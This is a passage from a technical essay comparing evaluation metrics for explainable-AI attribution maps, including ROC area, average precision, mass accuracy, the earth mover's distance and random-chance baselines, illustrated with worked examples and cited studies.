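| Interpolated counts at whole numbers of hits, joined by short straight lines | 0.558 |
| One straight line | 0.753 |

The straight line inflates a blank map's score even more. Many programs start the curve at a hit rate of 0 and a precision of 1, and the area under a line from there to the blank map's only point is 0.505, compared with 0.01 for a step. Map C, which has five hits and no false alarms, also scores 0.505 when steps are used.

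The error is common. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, examined ten programs that they estimate researchers had used in more than 3,000 published studies. In one test, a classifier marked each blood cell as belonging to a certain type or not, so every score was tied with many others. The ten programs returned six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Programs that joined the points on the precision-recall curve with steps generally gave the lowest values, and those that used straight lines gave the highest. The method also affected rankings. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first by some calculations and last by others. Most of the programs agreed on the ROC area.

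In scikit-learn, the function *average_precision_score* uses steps, but passing the points from *precision_recall_curve* to the general function *auc* joins them with straight lines. The choice makes little difference for maps without ties. With a point at every rank, straight lines give 0.189 instead of 0.206 for Map A and leave Map B at 0.804. Because the wrong method can raise a sparse map's score so much, Chen and colleagues ask researchers to report the program, its version and how it joins the points. For a map with only two values, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) supports not computing average precision, because the map has no graded scores. The evaluator can report the map's precision and hit rate instead.

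### The argument from rarity

The best-known argument for precision-recall curves is Saito and Rehmsmeier's *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). They simulated two classifiers with the same ROC area, 0.8, only one of which put many of its positive cases at the very top of the ranking. The precision-recall curves and the areas under them clearly separated the two classifiers.

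They also retested programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. One test set had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, a prevalence of 0.8%. RNAmicro had a higher ROC area than MiRFinder, 0.886 to 0.772. But MiRFinder had a higher precision-recall area, 0.106 to 0.054, because it did better among the highest-scored candidates. The two metrics disagree on these real data as they did on Maps A and B, which had nearly the same prevalence.

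According to *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, evaluators of retrieval-like tasks typically avoid the ROC area because the many correct rejections make it insensitive to small changes in how well a model handles the rare positive cases. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on predicting which members of a network are connected, found that the ROC area and the precision-recall area often ranked methods differently when the test data had ten negative cases for each positive one. It recommends the precision-recall area.

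The usual explanation is that the false alarm rate divides by the number of negative cases, so when there are very many negatives, even a large number of false alarms gives a low rate. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore calls the ROC area potentially deceptive under severe imbalance. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a classifier for imbalanced data, adds that even a large improvement in finding the rare cases may barely change the ROC area.

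Whether that is true depends on where the improvement happens. Maps A and B have the same number of unimportant features. Moving Map A's ten important features above its twenty false alarms makes the map perfect but raises the ROC area by only 0.02, while average precision rises by 0.79. Moving Map B's two low-ranked important features up to join the other eight also makes that map perfect, but it raises the ROC area by 0.10, which is not marginal.

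### How much each error costs

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this difference in where errors count, not rarity, is what should decide between the scores. Their first theorem writes both scores as averages over the important features. Let F be the false alarm rate at an important feature's score, and let the "firing rate" be the share of all features that score higher. Then, for long lists without ties,

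$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F], \qquad \text{average precision} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F}{\text{firing rate}}\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over important features, and π is the prevalence. Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the only difference is the division by the firing rate. That rate is small near the top of the list, so false alarms there lower average precision more.

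The finite version is easier to check by hand if each feature counts towards its own firing rate. Suppose an important feature has rank r and f unimportant features above it. Its contribution to the ROC area falls short of 1 by f/990 in the running example, and its contribution to average precision falls short by f/r:

| Important feature | Unimportant features above it | Loss in the ROC area | Loss in average precision |
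|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, rank 21 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Map A, rank 30 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Map B, ranks 1 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B, rank 504 | 495 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Each map's score is 1 minus the average of these losses over all ten features. In average precision, the loss for the feature at rank 21 is almost as large as the loss for the one at rank 504. This is sensible for a reader who stops after ten features and sees neither, but badly wrong for someone prepared to check thirty, who would see the first and miss the second.

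The second theorem is about correcting a single error, meaning an unimportant feature directly above an important one. Swapping the two always raises the ROC area by the same amount. McDermott and colleagues state that the gain in average precision is larger for an error higher up the list. Six features in the order no, yes, no, no, no, yes, where "yes" marks an important one, contain two such errors:

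| Order | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| no, yes, no, no, no, yes | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| yes, no, no, no, no, yes (upper error corrected) | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| no, yes, no, no, yes, no (lower error corrected) | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Either correction puts one more of the eight pairs in the right order, so the ROC area rises by 1/8. Average precision gains 0.25 from the upper correction and only 0.033 from the lower one.

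The second theorem is slightly too strong as a statement about average precision on a finite list. If the i-th important feature moves up from rank r to rank r − 1, the exact gain is

$$\frac{1}{n_1}\left(\frac{i}{r-1} - \frac{i}{r}\right) = \frac{i}{n_1\, r\,(r-1)}$$

The gain shrinks quickly as the rank r grows, but it also increases with i, the number of hits so far. In a list with five unimportant features, then four important ones, then one unimportant and one important, swapping the upper misordered pair adds 0.007 to average precision, while swapping the lower pair adds 0.009. The proof does not account for this because it treats the firing rate as fixed while the feature moves. The theorem is therefore better read as a strong tendency with exceptions.

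The tendency is strong over longer moves. Moving an important feature from rank 21 to rank 1 in Map A adds 0.095 to average precision, while moving one from rank 504 to rank 484 in Map B adds 0.00007, although both moves raise the ROC area by the same amount.

A third theorem, on fairness between groups of people, shows that if positive cases are much rarer in one group, the correction that most improves average precision will tend to be in the other. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by average precision favoured the 5% group, while choosing them by ROC area improved both groups together. The theorem assumes that scores in the group with rarer positives are accurate probabilities. Attribution scores are not probabilities, so the result doesn't apply directly to attribution maps.

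### Does rarity inflate the ROC area?

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) trace the argument for preferring the precision-recall area under class imbalance to a remark by Davis and Goadrich. They wrote that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" of performance when classes are very unequal, but did not test this. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that preferred the precision-recall area under imbalance, 167 of them without a citation. The others most often cited Davis and Goadrich, whose paper recommends looking at precision-recall curves but never recommends the area under them because of imbalance.

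Rarity doesn't inflate the ROC area. A random ranking averages 0.5 at any prevalence, and the area for the two normal curves with a d-prime of 2 is 0.92 whether 25% or 1% of features are important. For the same curves, average precision, computed for very long lists, falls from about 0.82 at 25% prevalence to 0.27 at 1%.

Richardson and colleagues found the same in simulations. They tested three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases with one, nine or 99 negatives per positive, and repeated each combination 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical ROC area and the ranking of the three stayed the same across these ratios, but the precision-recall areas changed drastically.

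However, these simulations drew the negative cases from the same distribution at every prevalence. Richardson and colleagues chose this design deliberately, to separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of changing scores. Real benchmarks don't always keep the two apart. The earlier example of adding background pixels to Map A's input shows how much the scores of those pixels matter:

| Version of Map A | ROC area | Average precision |
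|---|---|---|
| Original, 990 unimportant features | 0.980 | 0.206 |
| 9,000 more, all scoring below the important features | 0.998 | 0.206 |
| Ten times as many unimportant features at every score level | 0.980 | 0.027 |

Adding easy background pixels raises the ROC area without changing average precision. If the added pixels are as difficult as the existing background, average precision falls and the ROC area stays the same. The old complaint that rarity inflates the ROC area is therefore partly right when important features are rare because the images have wide, blank margins, where most methods give scores near zero. But the area rises because the added pixels are easy, and adding equally easy pixels to a balanced dataset would raise it too.

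Much of the remaining disagreement is about interpreting a single score rather than comparing two. In one of the simulations by Saito and Rehmsmeier, the same point on the ROC curve represents 500 hits in both datasets, but with 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Precision falls from 76% in the balanced data to 24% in the imbalanced data. A reader who sees only the ROC curve may well assume the higher precision. McDermott and colleagues reply that when the task is to choose between models, it matters whether the score rises with the right improvements, not how high it is. That is fair for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help someone who reads that an attribution method has a ROC area of 0.92 and wants to know whether to trust its brightest pixels.

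A ROC curve does not show the prevalence, which the first section's formula combines with the hit rate and false alarm rate to give precision. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, used the same relationship to predict a classifier's precision-recall curve on data with ten negatives per positive from its results on balanced data. The prediction closely matched the measured curve. Readers can therefore compute precision from a ROC curve published with its prevalence, but a ROC area is not enough even with the prevalence, because curves of different shapes can have the same area.

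Prevalence also affects how far the two scores can disagree. If a map ranks twenty unimportant features first and all the important ones next, as Map A does, its average precision is 0.21 when 10 of 1,000 features are important and 0.79 when 250 are. Its ROC area is about 0.98 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity doesn't determine which score suits a task. But a poor choice of score does more harm when important features are rare, which is one reason the dispute matters for attribution maps.

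### Readers at the top and searches further down

McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive and only the top of the list will be examined, for example when a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules. Someone who looks at the brightest patches of a heat map is in much the same position, so average precision suits them, particularly if it is unknown how many patches they will look at.

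Average precision can still penalize errors at the very first ranks too heavily. If a map ranks one unimportant feature first and all ten important features directly below it, that one error lowers its average precision from 1 to 0.798. This is slightly less than Map B's 0.804, although the map's top ten contain nine important features and Map B's contain eight. When the number of features on display is known, top-k precision measures more directly what the reader wants to know.

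Another task is to find features that a model relies on and nobody has noticed, such as a watermark or a patient's sex. Here a missed feature can be worse than an hour spent on false alarms. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area for comparable cases, such as early screening for cancer, where the aim is to miss as few patients as possible. Suppose an auditor can check fifty features, and a new version of Map B moves its two lowest-ranked important features from ranks 504 and 505 to ranks 49 and 50. The auditor then finds all ten important features instead of eight. The ROC area rises from 0.900 to 0.992, but average precision rises only from 0.804 to 0.838. The hit rate among the top fifty rises from 0.8 to 1, and it is the best score for this auditor because, unlike the ROC area, it ignores differences in ranking below the top fifty.

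For comparisons not tied to a particular use, McDermott and colleagues again favour the ROC area, because they see no reason to value one correction over another. But weighting all corrections equally is also a choice, and not an obviously neutral one for attribution maps, since hardly anyone will care whether a feature is at rank 600 or rank 700. It seems safer to report both scores with the prevalence, and to plot the curves when the scores disagree.

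Richardson and colleagues offer the partial ROC area as a compromise. Unlike average precision, it doesn't change with prevalence if the score distributions stay the same. In their simulations, limiting the false alarm rate to 10% was enough to separate classifiers with good and poor early retrieval. For Maps A and B, however, the partial areas are nearly equal at that limit, and only a stricter limit separates the maps.

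## Scores that use the size and position of attributions

The ROC area, average precision and top-k precision depend only on the ranking of the features, not on how much attribution each feature received or where the false alarms lie. Suppose ten important pixels score 1, one background pixel scores 90 and the other 989 score zero. The ROC area is 0.999, but the ten important pixels would be almost invisible in a heat map scaled to its brightest point. These scores also penalise a false alarm just outside a tumour's outline as much as one at the far end of the slide.

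### The share of attribution on important features

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced a score called relevance mass accuracy. Their images are computer-generated scenes with three to ten solid objects, and a network answers questions about them. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the important set is the sphere's pixels. The score divides the attribution on those pixels by the attribution on the whole image. Clark and colleagues use the same ratio in *XAI-TRIS*, with absolute values, and call it importance mass accuracy. With sᵢ for the score of feature i,

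$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\text{important}} |s_i|}{\sum_{\text{all } i} |s_i|}$$

Arras and colleagues wanted a score that only requires most of the attribution to lie on the object. Intersection over union favours maps that cover the whole object, but a network may need only part of it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the same reason for penalising false alarms and largely ignoring misses. Its "importance mass error" is one minus the mass accuracy, so lower values are better.

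Mass accuracy is closely related to precision. If m₁ is the average absolute score of the important features and m₀ that of the unimportant ones, then

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\pi m_1}{\pi m_1 + (1-\pi) m_0}$$

This is the first section's formula for precision, with average scores in place of the hit rate and false alarm rate, so mass accuracy depends on prevalence in the same way. Mass accuracy equals precision when every score in the map is 0 or 1. If every important feature scores 1 and every unimportant one scores 0.01, mass accuracy is 0.97 at a prevalence of 25% but only 0.50 at 1%. The ranking is perfect in both cases, but at 1% the small scores of the unimportant features add up to about as much as the scores of the important ones.

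Handling negative scores differently can also change the result. The function in xaitimesynth's *Metrics* adds up the raw scores and returns zero if the total isn't positive. For the five signed scores in the section on preparing labels, it returns 0. Taking absolute values first gives 0.58, and setting negative scores to zero gives 0.60. The raw ratio can also exceed 1. For example, if an important feature scores 0.6 and an unimportant one scores −0.4, the ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3.

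Arras and colleagues first reduce each pixel's three colour channels to one positive number. They tried ten ways to do this and reported the best one for each method and metric. Their results therefore show what each method can achieve, but someone without the labels couldn't tell which of the ten to use.

### The cost of moving attribution to the right place

The earth mover's distance uses position as well as size. It treats the map as piles of earth and asks how much work it would take to move them onto the important set. To compute it, take absolute values and divide them by their sum, so that the map's attribution adds up to 1. Then spread a total of 1 evenly over the important features as the target. If $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from feature i to feature j and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, the cost of the cheapest plan is

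$$\text{cost} = \min_{f} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

Each feature must send out exactly what it holds, and each important feature must receive exactly its share. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues turn this cost into a score by dividing it by the greatest distance between any two pixels and subtracting the result from 1:

$$\text{transport score} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost}}{d_{\max}}$$

*XAI-TRIS* subtracts the earth mover's distance from 1, so a perfect map scores 1. Gjølbye and colleagues don't subtract it from 1 but use the same name for their score, so 0.056 in their paper means the same as 0.944 in *XAI-TRIS*.

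### Attribution measured in standard deviations

A third score comes from research on eye movements, where it is called normalized scanpath saliency. *xaitimesynth* includes it as "Normalized Attribution Correspondence". It subtracts the map's mean s̄ from every score, divides by the map's standard deviation σ, and averages the results over the n₁ important features:

$$\text{standardised score} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\text{important}} \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma}$$

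A score of 1 means that the attributions of the important features are, on average, one standard deviation above the mean of the map. A score of 0 means their average is the same as that of the other features, and a negative score means it is lower.

This score has limits at any given prevalence π, although the documentation for xaitimesynth describes it as having no fixed range. It equals √((1 − π)/π) times the ordinary correlation between the map and the labels. The maximum is therefore 1.73 at a prevalence of 25% and 9.95 at 1%, so a score of 1.7 is nearly perfect at 25% but poor at 1%. Dividing the score by its maximum gives the correlation, which is easier to compare across datasets. If Map C's five positive scores are equal, its standardised score is 7.0 and its correlation is 0.71, the same as its MCC.

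### Ten positions in a row

Suppose an input has ten positions in a row, and positions 3 and 4 are important. The greatest distance between two positions is 9. If half the attribution is on position 3 and half on position 5, the plan with the least total movement shifts the second half one step to position 4. Total movement is the amount moved times the distance, here 0.5, so the transport score is 1 − 0.5/9, or 0.944. If the second half is on position 10 instead, it has to move six steps, so the total movement is 3 and the score is 0.667.

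| Where the attribution is | Mass accuracy | Transport score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| half on 3, half on 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| half on 3, half on 5 | 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.75 |
| half on 3, half on 10 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| all on 3 | 1.0 | 0.944 | 1.33 |
| all on 5 | 0 | 0.833 | −0.33 |
| equal on all ten | 0.2 | 0.711 | 0 |

Mass accuracy measures how much attribution went to the wrong positions but not how far away they are, so a false alarm at position 5 gets the same score as one at position 10. It also ignores misses, so the map with all its attribution on position 3 gets the maximum score. That score is correct if the model used only position 3, but too high if it used both important positions.

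The transport score separates the near false alarm from the distant one, but it gives 0.944 both to the map that misses position 4 and to the map that flags position 5 instead. It therefore can't distinguish a miss from a false alarm at the adjacent position. The standardised score gives these two maps 1.33 and 0.75, respectively, but doesn't account for distance.

The transport scores are also hard to interpret on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest possible score in this row is 0.278, for a map with all its attribution on position 10. A flat map, which contains no information, scores 0.711, higher than the map with half its attribution in the right place and half on position 10.

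### Near misses and hedging

Penalising near misses lightly makes sense when the labels are imprecise. Bylinskii and colleagues note that using distance lets a score fall gradually when the recorded positions contain errors. An eye tracker or an annotator outlining a tumour may be off by several pixels.

But this leniency is a drawback when the false alarms of interest are close to the important set. One version of the tetromino images was designed to expose such false alarms. Its smoothed background makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so background pixels near the tetromino act as suppressors. The greatest distance between pixels in a 64 by 64 image is about 89 pixels. A map with half its attribution on suppressors five pixels from where it belongs would therefore have a transport score of 0.97, even though its mass accuracy would be only 0.5.

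The earth mover's distance also penalises scattered misses only lightly, because attribution from nearby pixels can fill the gaps. When Bylinskii and colleagues set half of the above-average pixels to zero, it lost only 3% of the difference between its upper limit and chance, compared with 36% for the ROC area and 34% for the standardised score. It would penalise a large missed region far from any attribution much more heavily.

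The transport score can also be higher for a map that is wrong everywhere than for one that is partly right. Suppose four small important patches lie at the corners of a square 40 pixels wide, in a 64 by 64 image. If all the attribution is on one patch, it travels 34 pixels on average and the score is 0.62. If it is all in the empty middle of the square, the average distance is 28 pixels and the score is 0.68. Mass accuracy is 1 for the first map and 0 for the second. Bylinskii and colleagues call this hedging. The centred blob that scored so well on the ordinary ROC area had an average transport cost of 3.72, close to the 3.48 for one viewer's fixations and far below the 6.35 for a flat map. The standardised score separated the blob from the viewer more clearly, at 0.92 and 1.65 respectively.

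Taking distance into account doesn't always change the overall ranking, though. Bylinskii and colleagues found that the earth mover's distance ranked models of eye movements much as the ROC area and the standardised score did. They suggest that the models' mistakes were often completely wrong predictions rather than slightly misplaced ones. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing correlations between pixels before training improves attribution maps. Top-k precision and the transport score broadly agreed on which ways of removing the correlations worked best.

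### Part of the shape or its outline

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues found that popular attribution methods often did not significantly outperform edge detectors, which trace outlines without using the model. It would be worrying if the transport score ranked such outlines above a correct but partial explanation.

A small calculation shows that this can happen, but not with every outline. Suppose positions 3 to 6 of the ten are important, and each map below divides its attribution equally between two positions:

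| Strategy | Positions | Mass accuracy | Transport score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline just outside the shape | 2 and 7 | 0 | 0.833 |
| One end of the shape | 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.889 |
| Middle of the shape | 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.944 |
| Outline just inside the shape | 3 and 6 | 1 | 0.944 |

A map that highlights only the middle of the shape, or only one end, scores higher than a map that highlights the outline outside the edge. A map that highlights the outline inside the edge scores the same as the middle and higher than the end, because its attribution is spread more evenly over the target. The ranking therefore depends on which subset the map highlights and on which side of the edge the outline falls.

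### Rescaling changes the result

Squaring a positive map leaves every rank-based score unchanged, but it changes the three scores in this section. Maps A and B have only ranks so far, so suppose that each feature's score is 1 divided by its rank:

| Scores in the map | Mass accuracy, A | Mass accuracy, B | Standardised score, A | Standardised score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| square roots | 0.03 | 0.07 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
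| original | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| squares | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

Map B's mass accuracy ranges from 0.07 to 0.93, although the order of its features never changes. Higher powers would shift more of the attribution onto the top-ranked feature, so mass accuracy would approach 1 for Map B and 0 for Map A, which are their results in the pointing game. The transport score also changes. If positions 3 and 4 are important and a map puts 0.6 of its attribution on position 3 and 0.4 on position 10, squaring raises the score from 0.72 to 0.77.

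This is a practical problem because attributions often have no obvious scale. Arras and colleagues, for example, tested gradients both as they are and squared. For a greyscale image, the two versions rank the pixels identically once the signs are removed, so any difference in mass accuracy comes only from the squaring. Some methods return scores that add up to a change in the model's output, and a share of that total has a clearer meaning.

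The standardised score is the least sensitive of the three to changes in brightness, because adding a constant to every attribution doesn't affect it. By contrast, adding 0.01 to every attribution in the original Map B lowers the map's mass accuracy from 0.36 to 0.16.

Concentrating attribution on one feature can raise mass accuracy even when the map misses most of the important features. Suppose a map of the 1,000 features has a single positive score, on one of the ten important features. Its mass accuracy is 1, the maximum, but its ROC area is 0.55, its average precision is 0.11, and its standardised score is 3.1 out of a possible 9.95. A method that returns very sparse maps can therefore rank first on mass accuracy by finding one obvious important feature in each input.

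Evaluators can also tune a method on one of these scores. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings to minimise the earth mover's distance on one set of images and then scored the methods on another. Using separate sets prevents a method from benefiting from settings that happen to suit the images it is scored on, but the methods are still tuned with labels that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

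### When distance has a meaning

The transport score needs a distance between features, and its value depends on the size of the input. Shifting a whole map by one pixel lowers the score by at most 0.011 in a 64 by 64 image and 0.10 in an 8 by 8 one, the size used in the whitening experiments. Wide margins also raise the score. If the row of ten positions were part of a row of 100, the map with half its attribution on 3 and half on 10 would score 0.970 instead of 0.667. The calculation is also slow, as Bylinskii and colleagues point out, because the best plan depends on the whole map. With 4,096 pixels and 64 important ones, there are about 262,000 possible routes.

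Pixels and time steps have natural distances, and for molecules one could count the bonds between two atoms. Distance is less meaningful for words. In "She touches the heart of her Aunt", the word "of" is next to the important word "her", but a false alarm on "of" is no more reasonable than one on "heart".

In a table of patient records, the distance between age and blood pressure has no meaning. Using column numbers as positions would make the transport score depend on the order of the columns. If the ten positions were columns, swapping columns 5 and 10 would change the score from 0.667 to 0.944 without changing the explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, observe that tabular data "lack an inherent spatial structure". They give this as their reason for not using a version of the ROC area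 on tables, but the objection applies much better to the transport score, because the ROC area needs only a ranking.

One way around the problem is to set the distance between any two different features to 1. Only attribution that stays where it is then costs nothing, and the transport score becomes

$$\text{similarity} = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$$

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the map's attribution and qᵢ is its share of the target. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use this similarity score for all their data, including tables. It gives 0.5 to all three faulty maps in the first example: half on 3 and half on 5, half on 3 and half on 10, and all on 3. Misses and false alarms therefore lower the score by the same amount, wherever they are. The target doesn't have to be uniform. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure how much the model's output changes when they alter each feature and use those changes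 as the target, so a map has to match the relative importance of the features as well as their location.

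## Chance levels, averaging and uncertainty

The seven-word sentence and Map B have almost the same average precision, 0.81 and 0.80. But random rankings average 0.58 for the seven words and 0.016 for Map B's 1,000 features. A score of about 0.8 is therefore strong evidence that Map B's ranking is better than chance, but only weak evidence for the sentence's ranking.

### The average precision of a random ranking

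Most papers use the prevalence as the chance level for average precision. A random ranking spreads the important features evenly, so the share of important features among those ranked so far should stay near the prevalence. Bestgen (2015) showed in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* that this is an approximation. With five documents, two of them relevant, the prevalence is 0.40, but the average precision has a mean of 0.593 over the ten possible orders.

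The prevalence is too low as a chance level for average precision, because average precision uses only the ranks that hold an important feature, and that feature counts as a hit. For example, if an important feature has rank 1, precision at that rank is 1.

Take N features, R of them important, in random order. Rank i holds an important feature with probability R/N. When it does, each of the i − 1 features above it is important with probability (R − 1)/(N − 1), so the expected precision at that rank is

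$$\frac{1}{i}\left[1 + (i-1)\frac{R-1}{N-1}\right]$$

Multiplying by R/N, adding up all the ranks and dividing by R gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AP}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{i} + \left(1-\frac{1}{i}\right)\frac{R-1}{N-1}\right] = \frac{1}{N}\left[H + (N-H)\frac{R-1}{N-1}\right]$$

Here H is the N-th harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. Resta (2012) published a closed expression for this average in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*. In *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025) derive the mean and variance of average precision for the top k items, and the formula above is their result with k equal to N. They also give formulas for items that are each relevant independently with some probability, but those don't suit an attribution map, where the number of important features is known.

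For 1,000 features, H is about 7.49. With ten important ones, the formula gives (7.49 + 992.51 × 9/999)/1,000, or 0.0164, instead of the usual 0.01. Subtracting the prevalence π from the exact value leaves

$$\text{gap} = (1-\pi)\,\frac{H-1}{N-1}$$

With 600 or more features, the gap is below 0.01 at any prevalence. Bestgen found the same threshold by computing many cases.

### What normalisation corrects

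Baer and colleagues planted patterns of different lengths in their time series, so they rescaled the area under the precision-recall curve to allow for prevalence:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \pi}{1-\pi}$$

A perfect map has a normalised score of 1, and a random map should average 0. With average precision, however, a random map averages (H − 1)/(N − 1), however many features are important. This average is 0.0065 for 1,000 features, 0.03 for Baer and colleagues' 150 time steps and 0.27 for seven words. Replacing π with the exact chance level in both the numerator and the denominator lowers Map A's normalised score only slightly, from 0.197 to 0.192, but lowers the seven-word sentence's from 0.66 to 0.54.

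When very few features are important, the correction is still small on the normalised scale but large relative to the prevalence. With one important feature among 1,000, a random map has an expected average precision of 0.0075, which is 7.5 times the prevalence. If a paper used the prevalence as the chance level, an average precision reported as "seven times the chance level" could be noise.

When very few features are important, the chance level also depends heavily on how the program joins the points of the precision-recall curve. *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* derives the chance level separately for different ways of joining them. The precision-recall function in xaitimesynth starts every curve at a hit rate of 0 and a precision of 1, then joins the points with straight lines. This adds about 1/(2R) to a random map's score, where R is the number of important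 features. With 1,000 features, a random map then averages about 0.066 if ten are important and 0.504 if only one is. Normalising the 0.504 gives 0.50 instead of 0. Baer and colleagues also used straight lines, but with 30 or 60 important steps the effect is below 0.02. The safest way to find the chance level is to run the same evaluation program on a few thousand random maps.

Even an exact chance level doesn't make scores comparable between datasets. The two normal curves with a d-prime of 2 had an average precision of about 0.82 at 25% prevalence and 0.27 at 1%. Normalisation changes these to 0.76 and 0.26, although the detector is the same. In three of Baer and colleagues' four datasets with unequal pattern lengths, the class with the longer pattern had the higher normalised score. Prevalence may account for part of that difference, but not for the similar differences they found in four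 other datasets, where both classes had 60 important steps.

### How far luck can carry a single map

The ROC area has a simpler chance level, 0.5, but individual random maps can land far from it. For a random ranking without ties, the standard deviation is

$$\text{SD of the ROC area} = \sqrt{\frac{N+1}{12\,R\,(N-R)}}$$

With one important feature, the area is just the share of unimportant features ranked below it. That share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation is about 0.29. With more important features, the area averages several such shares, and the spread shrinks roughly with the square root of R. Adding unimportant features hardly helps. These are the averages and standard deviations for random rankings of 1,000 features:

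| Important features | ROC area | Average precision | Top-k precision, k = R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 ± 0.29 | 0.007 ± 0.040 | 0.001 ± 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.5 ± 0.09 | 0.016 ± 0.014 | 0.010 ± 0.031 |
| 250 | 0.5 ± 0.02 | 0.255 ± 0.014 | 0.250 ± 0.024 |

With ten important features, about 95% of random maps have a ROC area between 0.32 and 0.68, so an area of 0.65 on one image doesn't show that a map is better than random. Neither does a single hit in the top ten, which nearly one in ten random maps achieves. For the seven-word sentence, six of the 35 possible orders have an average precision at least as high as the example map's.

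The standard deviation of average precision needs care because the distribution is so skewed. One random map in a hundred ranks an important feature first, which gives it a score of at least 0.1, nearly six standard deviations above the average. Percentiles from simulated random maps are therefore more reliable than the usual rule of two standard deviations.

By these standards, Map A's area of 0.98 and Map B's 0.90 are both more than four standard deviations above 0.5, which would make either very unlikely by chance. But the formula assumes that every ordering of the features is equally likely, which is false for most image maps. Suppose the ten important features are neighbouring pixels and a method returns maps so smooth that neighbours always have nearly the same rank. The ten pixels then behave like a single feature, so a smooth map with its bright patch in a random place would reach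 0.90 about one time in ten, and 0.98 one time in fifty.

A more realistic reference comes from scoring each map against the labels of a different image. This keeps the smoothness of the maps and the shapes of the sets of important pixels, and removes credit for highlighting the middle of every image. It can't be used when the important pixels are the same in every image.

An area near 0.5 doesn't prove that a map is random either. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, points out that the usual test based on this area tests whether the area equals 0.5, which is a narrower question than whether the two groups of scores have the same distribution. If five of ten important features rank first and the other five rank last, as could happen when an evaluator mistakenly keeps the signs of the scores, the area is exactly 0.5, but the average precision is 0.504,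 about thirty times its chance level.

### Baselines that are harder to beat than noise

Averaging over many images removes most of the effect of chance. The average area for 100 independent random maps with ten important features each has a standard deviation of 0.009, so a method that averages 0.55 is clearly better than random. But a map can beat random ones without having anything to do with the model. Labelled objects tend to be bright, sharply outlined and near the centre of the picture, so almost any map that follows the contents of the image will score better than noise.

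In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues therefore included four maps that do not depend on the model: uniform noise, the absolute values of the input image, and the outputs of two edge filters. The Sobel filter measures how steeply brightness changes, and the Laplace filter measures how abruptly that slope changes.

Later watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues show that the edge filter and the raw input detect different problems. Adding a watermark to a test image roughly doubled the relative importance of the watermarked area, and the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, depending on the method. The watermark made the area brighter and added sharp edges, so either change could have increased the area's importance. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels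 low ones, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and a Laplace filter with absolute values gives the same output for both encodings.

The watermark still raised the area's importance for two of the five methods, Deconvolution and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), as it did for the edge filter. For Gradient SHAP and another version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the area's importance, as it did for the raw input. An evaluator who compared Gradient SHAP only with an edge filter could miss how closely its results follow the pixel values.

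An untrained copy of the network is a third useful baseline. It has the same architecture but random weights, so its maps' scores must come from the image, the architecture and the attribution method. The comparison goes back to Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed two tests, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). One randomises the network's weights, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. The maps should change a lot in both tests.

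*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) applied both tests to chest X-rays with boxes around signs of pneumonia, and measured the overlap between maps and boxes with the Dice score, another name for F1. As the network's layers were replaced with random ones, the overlap fell sharply for GradCAM, but not significantly for plain gradients, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, or XRAI. Little of the overlap for those three methods therefore depended on what the network had learned about pneumonia.

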